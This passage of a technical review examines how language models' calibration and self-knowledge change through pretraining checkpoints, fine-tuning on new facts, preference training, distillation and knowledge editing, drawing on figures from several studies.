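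They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the past answers of eight models, each marked right or wrong, to produce what they call a generalized correctness model. Given the same amount of training data, it beat judges specialised in a single model by 0.041 in AUROC on average. It was even better at predicting whether Qwen3-8B's answers were right than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, leaving out the name of the model that answered lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so knowing which model had answered helped little.

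That is what one would expect if models mostly find the same questions hard. Wang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the correctness models, tested one of those models on their contrast sets. It did slightly better than the oracle for Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA (0.808 against 0.795), but much worse for Marin 8B (0.704 against 0.840) and Olmo 3 32B (0.727 against 0.827). They explain that the outside judge can often answer the question correctly itself, and can then tell the two checkpoints' answers apart without any information about the checkpoints. It could correctly answer fewer of the questions on which the two stronger models had changed. A fixed outside judge will therefore become less useful as the model it assesses improves.

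This is a fair objection to relying on outside judges, but it doesn't show that self-judgment is better. Some of the gap in AUROC arises because an outside judge can't distinguish earlier checkpoints from later ones. On the balanced score, which removes this disadvantage, the correctness model beat the checkpoints' own consistency in five of the six cases, including both Marin cases.

A judge's own knowledge of the answer also complicates the results for self-judgment. In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues had an early checkpoint rate the late checkpoints' answers. On Marin 8B and Jeopardy, the early checkpoint with the early adapter reached an AUROC of 0.843. The late checkpoints reached 0.759 when rating their own answers with the same adapter, and the oracle reached 0.825. An early checkpoint can judge a later one well because different checkpoints tend to make different mistakes.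 Even if it would have answered the question wrong, it may rate the right answer as more plausible than the later checkpoint's error. Self-judgment should beat this control before it counts as evidence that confidence follows the model's own knowledge. Consistency beat it in five of six cases and the early adapter in three.

So a contrast set stops a judge from relying on difficulty, but a judge that can see the answers can still rely on general knowledge. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, avoided this by using only the questions. They trained probes on one model's activity as it read a question, to predict either its own success or that of another model of similar size. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. Over all questions, a model's own activity usually predicted its success no better than another model's activity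 did.

On the questions where the models differed, a model's own internal states predicted its correctness better than other models' did for facts, but not for mathematics. The advantage was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC on TriviaQA, where the comparison included a larger 32-billion-parameter model. It was absent in the early layers, appeared between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, and then grew, as we would expect if it came from retrieving particular facts. This agrees with the small difference that Kadavath and colleagues found between two models in 2022. Xiao and colleagues are right that most of the skill of predicting correct answers is common to all models, but a little of it is specific to each model, and an update can change that part.

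### Judges that agree on one checkpoint and differ on another

An adapter trained on an early checkpoint can work on a late one even though the weights have changed greatly. For Olmo 3 7B, the cosine similarity between the weights at 10% and 100% of pretraining is 0.37 (identical weights would give 1). Wang and colleagues tested pairs of checkpoints in both directions, using all TriviaQA questions.

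| Adapter trained at | AUROC at 10% of pretraining | AUROC at 100% of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of pretraining | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| 100% of pretraining | 0.671 | 0.885 |

The two adapters perform almost equally on the finished model but are far apart on the early one, so they must work differently. Wang and colleagues suggest that internal features formed early in training tend to persist while new ones keep appearing. An adapter trained early can use only the early features, which should still be there later, whereas one trained late may rely on features the early model lacked. Developers need transfer from early to late, which is the direction that works. These figures come from a single training run, though, and because they cover all questions, they include the confound that contrast sets remove.

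Another experiment shows that a judge can succeed on one checkpoint and fail on a later one. Wang and colleagues trained an adapter on two checkpoints at once, with correct labels for the earlier and random labels for the later. Its judgments of the later checkpoint generally collapsed, while its judgments of the earlier one did not get worse. Many rules fit a single checkpoint's labels equally well, and nothing in the training data favours the ones that depend on whether the model knows the fact.

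Training an adapter on several checkpoints discourages it from relying on features that happen to go with right answers in one checkpoint but not in the next. With Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, separate oracle adapters for each late checkpoint had a balanced score of 0.351, and a single adapter trained on all of them had 0.379. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained one adapter on all the checkpoints' weights but only one checkpoint's answers, and it kept most of the gain, at 0.373. Separate adapters trained on all the checkpoints' answers, but each on only its own checkpoint's weights, scored 0.360. The gain therefore seems to come more from training on several versions of the network than from having more examples.

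Training on several checkpoints helps less consistently when adapters have to work on future checkpoints. On Jeopardy, training on all three early Marin checkpoints instead of one raised the balanced score from 0.240 to 0.397. On TriviaQA, it raised the AUROC on Marin's contrast sets from 0.642 to 0.806, but the balanced score hardly changed (0.221 to 0.227). Nearly all of the AUROC gain came from giving higher confidence to the later checkpoint, whether the model had learned or forgotten the fact. For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, neither measure improved.

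Models' explanations of their own behaviour can also change as that behaviour changes during training. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether removing a cue, such as a hint, would change their response, using labels from an earlier checkpoint. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. This happened only when the training also kept behaviour close to the original.

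### Confidence about people a model has never read about

Contrast sets consist of questions that a model could answer at some point, so they don't show what happens to its confidence about facts it was never trained on. Those facts are hard to identify when the training text is real. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *How do language models learn facts?* by inventing the facts. They trained a small network of 44 million weights from scratch on biographies of 64,000 imaginary people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and home town. They then tested it on each person with wordings it had not seen for that person, to measure knowledge of the people rather than memory of the sentences.

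The network learned in three phases. It quickly learned how common each value was, such as how many people came from Shanghai. Its performance then plateaued while it formed the attention patterns that link a name to a fact, and this plateau lasted longer when there were more people. It learned who came from where only after the plateau.

A model that knows nothing about a person should give each possible value its overall frequency. If value a has frequency p(a), the average penalty for such predictions (the loss, which is lower for better predictions) equals the entropy of the distribution:

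H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

A model's average loss on people who never appear in training can't be lower than H, and a higher loss means that the model puts too much probability on wrong values. Zucchet and colleagues measured this loss on 16,000 people held out of training. It stayed near H during the plateau and rose above it soon afterwards, when the network began to learn about the people in its training data. Learning about those people made the network overconfident about people it had not seen.

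The model was still less confident about people it had not read about than about people it had, putting less probability on its top choice. Its calibration failed on unseen people, but its confidence partly separated them from familiar ones, so a detector could catch some of these errors. However, the model is tiny and had no way to decline to answer. Its confidence was also measured as the raw probability of the next token, which may behave differently from a trained judgment of confidence.

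The overconfidence also interferes with later learning. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training only on new people, the network lost much of what it knew about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back in helped it recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns barely changed, and a simpler network with no attention layers showed the same losses, which suggests the damage is in the layers that store the facts.

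## What does fine-tuning on new facts do to self-knowledge?

After pretraining, developers often add knowledge by fine-tuning, which changes the model more abruptly than pretraining does between two checkpoints. In pretraining, a fact appears in many kinds of text, whereas a fine-tuning set may contain only questions and short answers. The model then learns a way of responding as well as the facts. Fu and colleagues tested seven models, and one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, lost nearly all of its self-knowledge after such training.

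### Training on answers, on judgments, or on both

The seven models were six from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. In answer training, a model learned the correct answers to a set of trivia questions. In judgment training, it learned to say whether it could answer a question correctly. Each model was trained in three separate ways: answer training alone, judgment training alone, and answer training followed by judgment training. The test questions were not in the training set.

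| Model | Accuracy, before → after answer training | AUROC before | AUROC after answer training | AUROC after judgment training | AUROC after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.732 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.784 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.777 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.812 | 0.824 |
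| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.792 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.717 | 0.735 |

Answer training raised accuracy in all seven models and lowered AUROC in six. Because the test questions were new, most of the accuracy gain can't have come from learning their answers. The models probably got better at producing facts they had already learned, for example by learning the short-answer format. This still changed which questions they got right, and their judgments didn't adjust enough to match.

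AUROC fell in six of the seven models, but only the 3-billion-parameter model had a large fall, of 0.220. The 14-billion-parameter model's AUROC did not fall. The two smallest models were close to chance before the training, so their scores had little room to fall. The other three fell by only 0.026 to 0.042. With 1,000 test questions, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.016, so changes that small are hard to distinguish from noise in a single run.

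The models also went wrong in different directions, some towards illusions (a mistaken "yes") and others towards omissions (a mistaken "no").

| Model | Illusions: before → after answers → after both | Omissions: before → after answers → after both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% → 1% → 7% | 85% → 98% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% → 62% → 35% | 38% → 36% → 26% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% → 18% → 28% | 68% → 86% → 27% |
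| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 36% → 57% | 20% → 39% → 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% → 59% → 79% | 19% → 15% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62% → 73% → 65% | 8% → 8% → 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% → 70% → 95% | 16% → 25% → 2% |

After answer training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 answered more questions correctly, but when asked whether they knew the answer, they output "no" for more of the questions they got right. The two largest Qwen models output "yes" for more of the questions they got wrong. The 3-billion-parameter model got worse in both ways. It output "yes" for 14% of the questions it answered correctly and 18% of those it answered wrongly, so a "yes" was no longer a useful sign that its answer was right.

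Judgment training raised AUROC in all seven models, and it worked about as well or better after answer training. The models also kept most of their gains in accuracy. These results suggest that answer training had left the information needed for good judgments in the network. But Fu and colleagues didn't use a contrast set, so the AUROC gains may partly reflect the general difficulty of the questions. That difficulty might account for most of the smallest model's jump from 0.519 to 0.732.

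Better ranking didn't produce a sensible cut-off between "yes" and "no" either. After both kinds of training, the 14-billion model said "yes" to 79% of the questions it got wrong, up from 50% at the start. This is probably because, once a model has learned the answers to its training questions, the correct judgment on most of them is "yes", so it learns to say "yes" too readily.

### Why the size of the effect is uncertain

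Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers in several experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | Accuracy on new questions | AUROC on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of seven models | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 |
| Comparison of model sizes, with exact matching of answers | 47% → 56% | 0.735 → 0.592 |
| Main comparison of methods | 67% → 55% | 0.688 → 0.519 |
| Three repeated runs, on average | 67% → 52% | 0.688 → 0.627 |

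The fall in AUROC ranges from 0.042 to 0.169. Chance differences between training runs can't explain this range, because the three repeated runs differed by less than 0.02, so the training settings must matter a great deal. For example, the repeated runs used a batch size of eight per processor, while the main comparison used one.

Even the direction of the errors depended on the experiment. Answer training made Qwen2.5-7B more likely to answer "no" in the comparison of seven models, but in the main comparison it answered "yes" to almost every question.

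The main comparison is also flawed because the update damaged the model. Accuracy rose from 68% to 87% on the questions used in training but fell from 67% to 55% on new ones. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, it fell from 53% to 22%. Some of the loss of self-knowledge may come from this general damage. But a gentler update, developed for Fu and colleagues' remedy, left accuracy on new questions at 68%, and AUROC still fell from 0.688 to 0.603. That fall is a better estimate of how an update affects self-knowledge when it leaves the rest of the model intact, though it comes from one model and one set of questions.

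The harm extended beyond new questions and yes/no judgments. On the questions used in training, AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.458, so the model couldn't distinguish the answers it had learned from the ones it had missed. On new questions, the AUROC of a score based on the probability of the answer's tokens fell from 0.730 to 0.541. Measuring how often sampled answers agreed in meaning gave an AUROC of 0.567 after the update, so a developer could not have avoided the problem by switching to either measure.

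Results for Llama 3.1 8B varied too. In a second experiment, its AUROC fell from 0.646 to 0.526 or 0.503, depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With the higher rate, judgment training after answer training produced a high AUROC of 0.836, but the model lost nearly all its knowledge of the answers and got only 8.6% of the questions right. Halving the rate gave a lower AUROC of 0.749 but an accuracy of 73.5%.

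Judgment training failed on two older models, the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. Their AUROC started near chance, at 0.520 and 0.525, and was 0.500 after answer training, after judgment training and after both, even though they learned to answer more questions. Fu and colleagues conclude that labels of right and wrong aren't always enough to produce a useful judgment. But a model that assigns the same confidence to every question also scores exactly 0.500, so the training may have made these models give the same confidence every time.

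### Does training on unknown facts teach a model to guess?

AI researchers had suspected for some time that fine-tuning could harm self-knowledge. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, and others argued that training a model to give answers it has no basis for also teaches it a habit of answering without one. For example, if the training data gives the birthplace of an obscure poet the model knows nothing about, the model learns to name a town when the honest reply would be that it doesn't know.

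Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested part of this idea on Google's PaLM 2. They first sorted factual questions by what the model already knew. For each question, they used ten prompts, each with four different worked examples, and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. A fact counted as unknown if none of these answers was right, which was true of 36% of the questions. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

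The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to reproduce the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple equation describes most of the variation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned / all training facts)

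If half of the training facts are unknown, a model should answer about 40.6% of the test questions correctly when it has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned the unknown half too. A model trained only on unknown facts lost much more accuracy. On test questions that the original model had always answered correctly, the trained model scored 96% at the best stopping point and 56% after 50 passes.

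These results show that learning new facts can make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. They don't show that it becomes more willing to guess, because Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) belongs to a line of work that addresses the original suspicion more directly. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which reviews such work, fine-tuned models respond to unknown questions the way they were trained to respond to unknown examples. On this account, a model trained to give specific answers to those examples will also give specific answers when it lacks knowledge, while a model trained to reply "I don't know" will tend to say that.

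### Interference between similar names

Later work points to a different cause for the lost answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with small open models, training them on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained only known facts, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the drop.

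The researchers considered three explanations. The model might have learned to answer without a basis, it might have run out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To tell these apart, they taught the model which country each of a set of invented places was in. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly, and both gave it the same practice in answering without prior knowledge and the same number of facts to store.

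Fine-tuning on a million invented places lowered accuracy on real ones by 39 points when the invented names looked real and by at most 4 when they were identifiers. The team also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing parts of the realistic names with random characters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

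| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy after learning 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each name has a vector, called its key, that points to an answer. Learning a new fact changes the score of a possible answer y to an old question by

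change in score = η · (effect on answer y) · (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate and the last term measures how much the new and old keys overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar keys. An identifier pushes just as hard but overlaps with Milan much less. The account also predicts that a model will first lose the facts for which the right answer was only slightly ahead of its nearest rival.

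Interference explains the forgetting well, but the experiment doesn't rule out that models also learn to guess. The guessing hypothesis is about questions a model can't answer, while Kaplan and colleagues measured drops in accuracy on questions it could answer before. A model might also learn to guess only about names that resemble those in its training set, which would again make the identifiers look harmless.

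Both causes should produce more illusions. Learning to guess would make the model answer where it should decline. Interference would change an answer while leaving the question as familiar as before, so a judgment based on familiarity would still be "yes". But in Fu and colleagues' comparison of seven models, illusions became less common in three, and omissions became more common in four. Neither cause explains the increase in omissions. One possible explanation is that training on short answers changes how a model responds to any yes/no prompt, whatever it knows.

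Both causes suggest ways to reduce the errors, though these may not improve the model's judgment of what it knows. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* proposes adding a small number of known facts late in training, which reduced hallucination. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier version. This cut the loss of accuracy from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

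### Confidence about unrelated questions

Learning about one subject can also worsen a model's stated confidence on another. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. The researchers then had it answer questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and state its confidence from 0 to 100.

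Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the invented authors from 53.5% to 83.5%. On TruthfulQA, it worsened the Brier score by 14.7 points, or 0.147 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also tried a method that takes smaller steps when the model is doing badly on the current examples. They had shown that the harm a step can do to old abilities has an upper bound that depends mainly on η√L, where η is the learning rate and L the loss on the current examples. To keep this product constant, they set

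η = κ / √L

with κ a fixed number. The model learned the authors almost equally well, at 83.3%, and its Brier score worsened by 9.1 points.

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as confidence, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by 13.9 points. If a model's confidence were always 100%, its Brier score would equal its error rate, so that loss of accuracy would worsen the score by 13.9 points. The score actually worsened by 14.7 points, which is close to what one would expect if the model gave more wrong answers with no drop in confidence.

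With the adjusted learning rate, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, so more wrong answers can explain little of the 9.1-point rise, assuming the accuracy and confidence tests are comparable. The method protected the model's knowledge much better than its ability to judge what it knows.

Other ways of limiting forgetting had a similar weakness. With low-rank adapters, the model learned the facts about the authors well, at 82.3%, but its Brier score worsened by 14.9 points. Ignoring the tokens the model finds hardest to predict worsened the score least, by 1.9 points, but the model learned almost nothing about the authors. Prashant and colleagues ran these confidence tests on only one small model.

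### Overconfidence from training on preferences

Fine-tuning can change a model's confidence even when its purpose isn't to teach facts. After pretraining, developers commonly train a model to produce answers that human raters prefer. Raters can prefer an answer whether or not the model's probabilities match its accuracy, so this training can disturb a match that existed after pretraining.

The best-known example is GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 technical report compared the model's calibration on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this later training. The expected calibration error rose from 0.007, which is almost perfect, to 0.074. Kadavath and colleagues had found the same problem in an Anthropic model in 2022, and largely corrected it by making all of the model's probabilities less extreme by the same factor. Such a correction improves calibration but leaves discrimination largely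 unchanged.

### Learning certainty from a teacher that has seen the answer

On-policy distillation, a newer form of training, can make a model confident without grounds. The model attempts a task, and a second copy of it, the teacher, scores each token of the attempt with the help of extra information, such as a worked solution. Training then makes the model's probabilities more like the teacher's. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Certainty* that if the attempt ends with a stated confidence, the model also learns the teacher's confidence, which depends on information the model won't have.

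Suppose a model solves a certain problem in three attempts out of ten. The teacher has the solution in front of it, so it is nearly always right and gives its confidence as 1.0. The model learns to state 1.0 as well, but it won't have the solution when a user asks. Let μ(x) be the model's chance of success on problem x, and μ_T(x, z) the teacher's chance when it also has the information z. If that information helps on average, then

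E[μ_T(x, z) − μ(x)] > 0

so the teacher's confidence is too high for the model, even if it is exactly right for the teacher.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chemistry questions and on tasks that require using software tools. As a remedy, they have the model attempt each problem eight times without help. They then replace the confidence stated in both the model's text and the teacher's with the share of attempts that succeeded. They repeat the attempts throughout training, so the target confidence rises as the model improves.

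The table shows results before distillation, after distillation from worked examples, and after the same distillation with the remedy. Strict ranking is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Ties get no credit, so strict ranking is lower than AUROC when a model often repeats the same confidence score.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Strict ranking |
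|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 31% → 49% → 50% | 90% → 97% → 38% | 0.587 → 0.486 → 0.266 | 0.307 → 0.387 → 0.599 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 65% → 68% → 71% | 97% → 100% → 70% | 0.324 → 0.321 → 0.228 | 0.396 → 0.085 → 0.555 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | 34% → 45% → 45% | 83% → 88% → 53% | 0.492 → 0.429 → 0.176 | 0.488 → 0.397 → 0.568 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tools | 54% → 68% → 72% | 91% → 98% → 89% | 0.367 → 0.304 → 0.177 | 0.351 → 0.503 → 0.580 |

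Distillation raised average confidence in every case, as expected from the argument. Accuracy rose by more than confidence in Zhang and colleagues' figures, although they describe distillation as making overconfidence worse. The gap between the two narrowed in all four cases here, and in four others where the teacher saw one of the model's own successful attempts. Calibration improved slightly because the models became more capable while their stated confidence stayed near 100%.

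Fine-tuning on new facts most clearly damaged how the models ranked their answers by confidence, but only in two of four cases. For Qwen3-8B on the tool tasks, strict ranking fell from 0.396 to 0.085 because the model gave nearly every answer a confidence of 1.0. Ranking also fell for Olmo on chemistry, but it rose in the other two cases.

The remedy improved calibration and ranking in all four cases without a meaningful loss of accuracy. An alternative is to reward a model for right answers and penalise it for misplaced confidence. Qwen3-8B reached 66% and 62% accuracy on chemistry with two such methods, compared with 75% for ordinary reward training. The remedy reached 80% when used with the version of distillation that uses the model's own successes, and its calibration error was as low as theirs. But the remedy can overcorrect. Qwen3-8B's average confidence on chemistry in the table is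 38%, although it was right half the time.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on one task and then the other. When Qwen3-8B learned the tool tasks first and chemistry second, its strict ranking on chemistry was 0.230, compared with 0.387 after training on chemistry alone. In the opposite order, its strict ranking on the tool tasks was zero, meaning no right answer had higher confidence than any wrong one. They call this "calibration forgetting", but in both orders they tested the model on the task it had learned last. The results therefore show that earlier training can make it harder to learn good confidence on a new task, but not whether learning the new task harmed confidence on the old one.

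With the remedy, strict ranking in these two tests was 0.662 and 0.510. Olmo did less well. After learning chemistry and then the tool tasks, it was right 68% of the time, but its average confidence was 43%. Its calibration error was 0.285, hardly better than the 0.294 without the remedy.

The improvement in ranking also did not reliably carry over to a task outside the training. When Qwen3-8B had trained only on the tool tasks, its strict ranking on chemistry was 0.348 with the remedy and 0.353 without it. Its average confidence was 33% with the remedy and 96% without it, but the lower confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

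## What does editing single facts do to confidence?

Fine-tuning changes a model's answers to many questions at once, along with its style of answering, so it is hard to tell which change disrupted its confidence. Knowledge editing aims to change one fact and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Researchers know which answer should change, so they can measure confidence in the edited fact separately from confidence in everything else.

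### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

Many editing methods build on ROME (rank-one model editing) and its successor MEMIT (mass-editing memory in a transformer), both developed by Meng and colleagues. The first step is to locate the fact, which Meng and colleagues did with causal tracing, the technique Fu and colleagues later applied to judgments. Meng and colleagues found that recall depends most on activity in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rest of the procedure with an edit that changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English.

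Each of these layers contains a large weight matrix W, which the methods treat as a store of keys and values. The key k is the activity that enters the matrix at the token "Darrieux". The value is what comes out, Wk, and later layers draw on it for facts about her. The method first searches for a new value, v*, that would make the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". It then solves for a small weight change Δ that makes the old key produce the new value, while disturbing the output for a sample of other keys kⱼ as little as possible:

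minimise ‖(W + Δ)k − v*‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

Here λ sets how much weight the other keys get. In ROME, the change has the form Δ = c·kᵀ, a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. This changes the output for any other input z by c(k · z), so the disturbance grows with the overlap between z and the edited key k. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this overlap is almost never exactly zero, so even one edit slightly disturbs other facts. MEMIT solves for many facts together and spreads the change over several layers.

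An edit of this kind keeps the subject and replaces the object, just as the psychologists' A-B, A-D design keeps the cue and replaces the answer. In that design, a familiar cue made people feel surer of an answer whether or not they had learned it well. The edit also changes the value that the key retrieves but not the key itself. When the model reads the same question again, its activity before the edited layer is identical, so the edit can't change a familiarity signal that forms there. It could change signals in later layers, because the new value passes through them.

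A judgment that doesn't change after an edit can still be right. If the model knew that Darrieux spoke French and now reliably answers "English", "I know" was correct before the edit and is still correct when scored against the new answer. An unchanged judgment is wrong if the edit supplies an answer that the model still judges it lacks, or if the edit displaces the old answer without reliably installing the new one and the model still judges that it knows.

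### Probabilities too low for the accuracy

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, measured confidence in edited facts for ten open models (five base models and a preference-trained version of each). They compared three kinds of editing. ROME changes a few weights directly. MEND trains small auxiliary networks that turn an ordinary training step into a targeted edit. IKE leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt.

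Each edit introduced a deliberately false claim, such as that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria. The researchers asked about each claim in the wording used for the edit and in a reworded version. They counted the true answer as correct before the edit and the false one as correct after it. They measured confidence as the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

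When the question kept its original wording, eight of the ten models gave the new answer at least 93% of the time after a ROME edit, and their average confidence was 2 to 6 points below their accuracy. Rewording the question made more difference. The table shows results for reworded questions from one of the two datasets. A negative gap means confidence was lower than accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy of base model, before → after ROME | Gap in base model, before → after | Gap in preference-trained version, before → after |
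|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18% → 53% | −3.2 → −10.4 | +10.4 → +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% → 67% | +7.6 → −14.3 | +13.2 → −8.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25% → 69% | −12.3 → −14.3 | +3.8 → −8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% → 67% | −3.1 → −15.7 | −1.6 → −12.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% → 38% | −1.5 → −2.1 | +5.3 → −0.5 |

The gap moved in the negative direction in all ten models, though the change was within the margin of error for the base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. On the second dataset, ZsRE, ROME left six of the ten models clearly underconfident. MEND often failed to install the new fact, and its effect on confidence had no consistent direction. After MEND edits, Llama 2 gave the new answer to only 8% of the reworded questions, and its confidence was 7 points too high. Underconfidence therefore seems to accompany successful edits.

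Part of the shift is arithmetic. Average confidence lies between 0 and 1, so a model that gets everything wrong can't be underconfident, and any update that takes its accuracy from near zero to near 100% will tend to move it from overconfidence towards underconfidence. Qwen2.5's accuracy of exactly 0% before editing also looks like an answer-format problem, since a model of that size should know DiCaprio's nationality. The reworded questions are more informative than the original ones because accuracy after editing was 38% to 69%, which leaves room for either overconfidence or underconfidence.

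The last column shows that two opposite errors can cancel, since preference training tends to raise confidence above accuracy and editing lowers it. After ROME, the preference-trained version had a gap closer to zero in all five pairs, averaging −5 points compared with −11 for the base models. With IKE, this was true of only three pairs. For Llama 3.2, the published IKE results for reworded questions are identical in both versions, which may be a copying error. Even where the errors cancel, only the average level of confidence improves. Hasegawa and colleagues didn't test whether confidence distinguished successful edits from failed ones.

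### Why editing doesn't produce calibrated probabilities

Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that models end up underconfident because an edit succeeds as soon as the new answer is more probable than any other. Suppose that after an edit, a model gives the new answer, "English", a probability of 0.5 and "French" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words. It will answer "English", and the edit counts as a success. After a hundred edits like this, accuracy would be 100% and average confidence 50%.

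Pretraining does push probabilities towards frequencies. If a certain word follows a certain kind of phrase 70% of the time, the average loss for giving it probability p is

loss = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7. An edit has only one target, which is always right, so its loss is lowest at p = 1. Editing methods stop short of that because they limit the number of steps and the size of the change. The final probability depends on where they stop, and nothing in the procedure relates it to how often the model will answer correctly when someone words the question differently. An edit that continued to p = 1 wouldn't be calibrated either, since the model would be certain even of edits that fail under rewording.

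This explanation is plausible but untested, and Hasegawa and colleagues say it needs a mathematical analysis. It also can't be the whole explanation, because IKE doesn't optimise any probability, yet the gap moved in the negative direction in nine of the ten models that used it. With IKE, the new fact in the prompt conflicts with the old one in the weights, and that conflict could lower the probability of whichever answer the model gives.

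Later edits can also lower a model's confidence in an earlier one. Reddy and Kuo (2025), in *CaseEdit*, taught Llama 3.2 3B unusual facts about household objects, such as that a butter knife is for tightening screws, and recorded the probabilities it gave to five multiple-choice answers. They used AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT that restricts the weight change to directions meant to spare existing knowledge. One edit moved most of the probability to the new answer. As they added up to 200 unrelated edits, this probability gradually fell, though not enough to overturn the correction. The decline would make the model underconfident only if its accuracy on edited facts fell less than its confidence.

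### Asking the model after a MEMIT edit

Fu and colleagues tested another measure of confidence besides answer probability, the yes/no judgment a model makes before it answers. They used MEMIT to edit 200 ZsRE facts in a single batch, and also tested the model on 1,000 trivia questions whose answers they had not edited.

| Questions | Accuracy, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
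| 200 edited facts | 3.5% → 64.0% | 0.594 → 0.553 |
| 1,000 unedited questions | 63.3% → 62.7% | 0.726 → 0.709 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that a model's judgment of what it knows also fails to keep pace with its knowledge under this kind of update. The two falls in AUROC are weak evidence for that. An accuracy of 3.5% on 200 questions means seven correct answers, so the first AUROC compares seven questions with 193 and has a standard error of roughly 0.12. The fall of 0.041 from that score is much smaller than the error, so it is almost no evidence of a real change. On the unedited questions, the fall of 0.017 is about as large as the standard error of a single score, although using the same questions both times makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The experiment also covered only one edit of one model.

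The score of 0.553 after the edit is more informative by itself. The model answered 128 of the questions correctly and 72 wrongly, which gives a standard error of about 0.04. It was therefore little or no better than chance at telling which edits had worked. It had gained about 120 correct answers, but it was far worse at telling which questions it could answer than it was on ordinary trivia.

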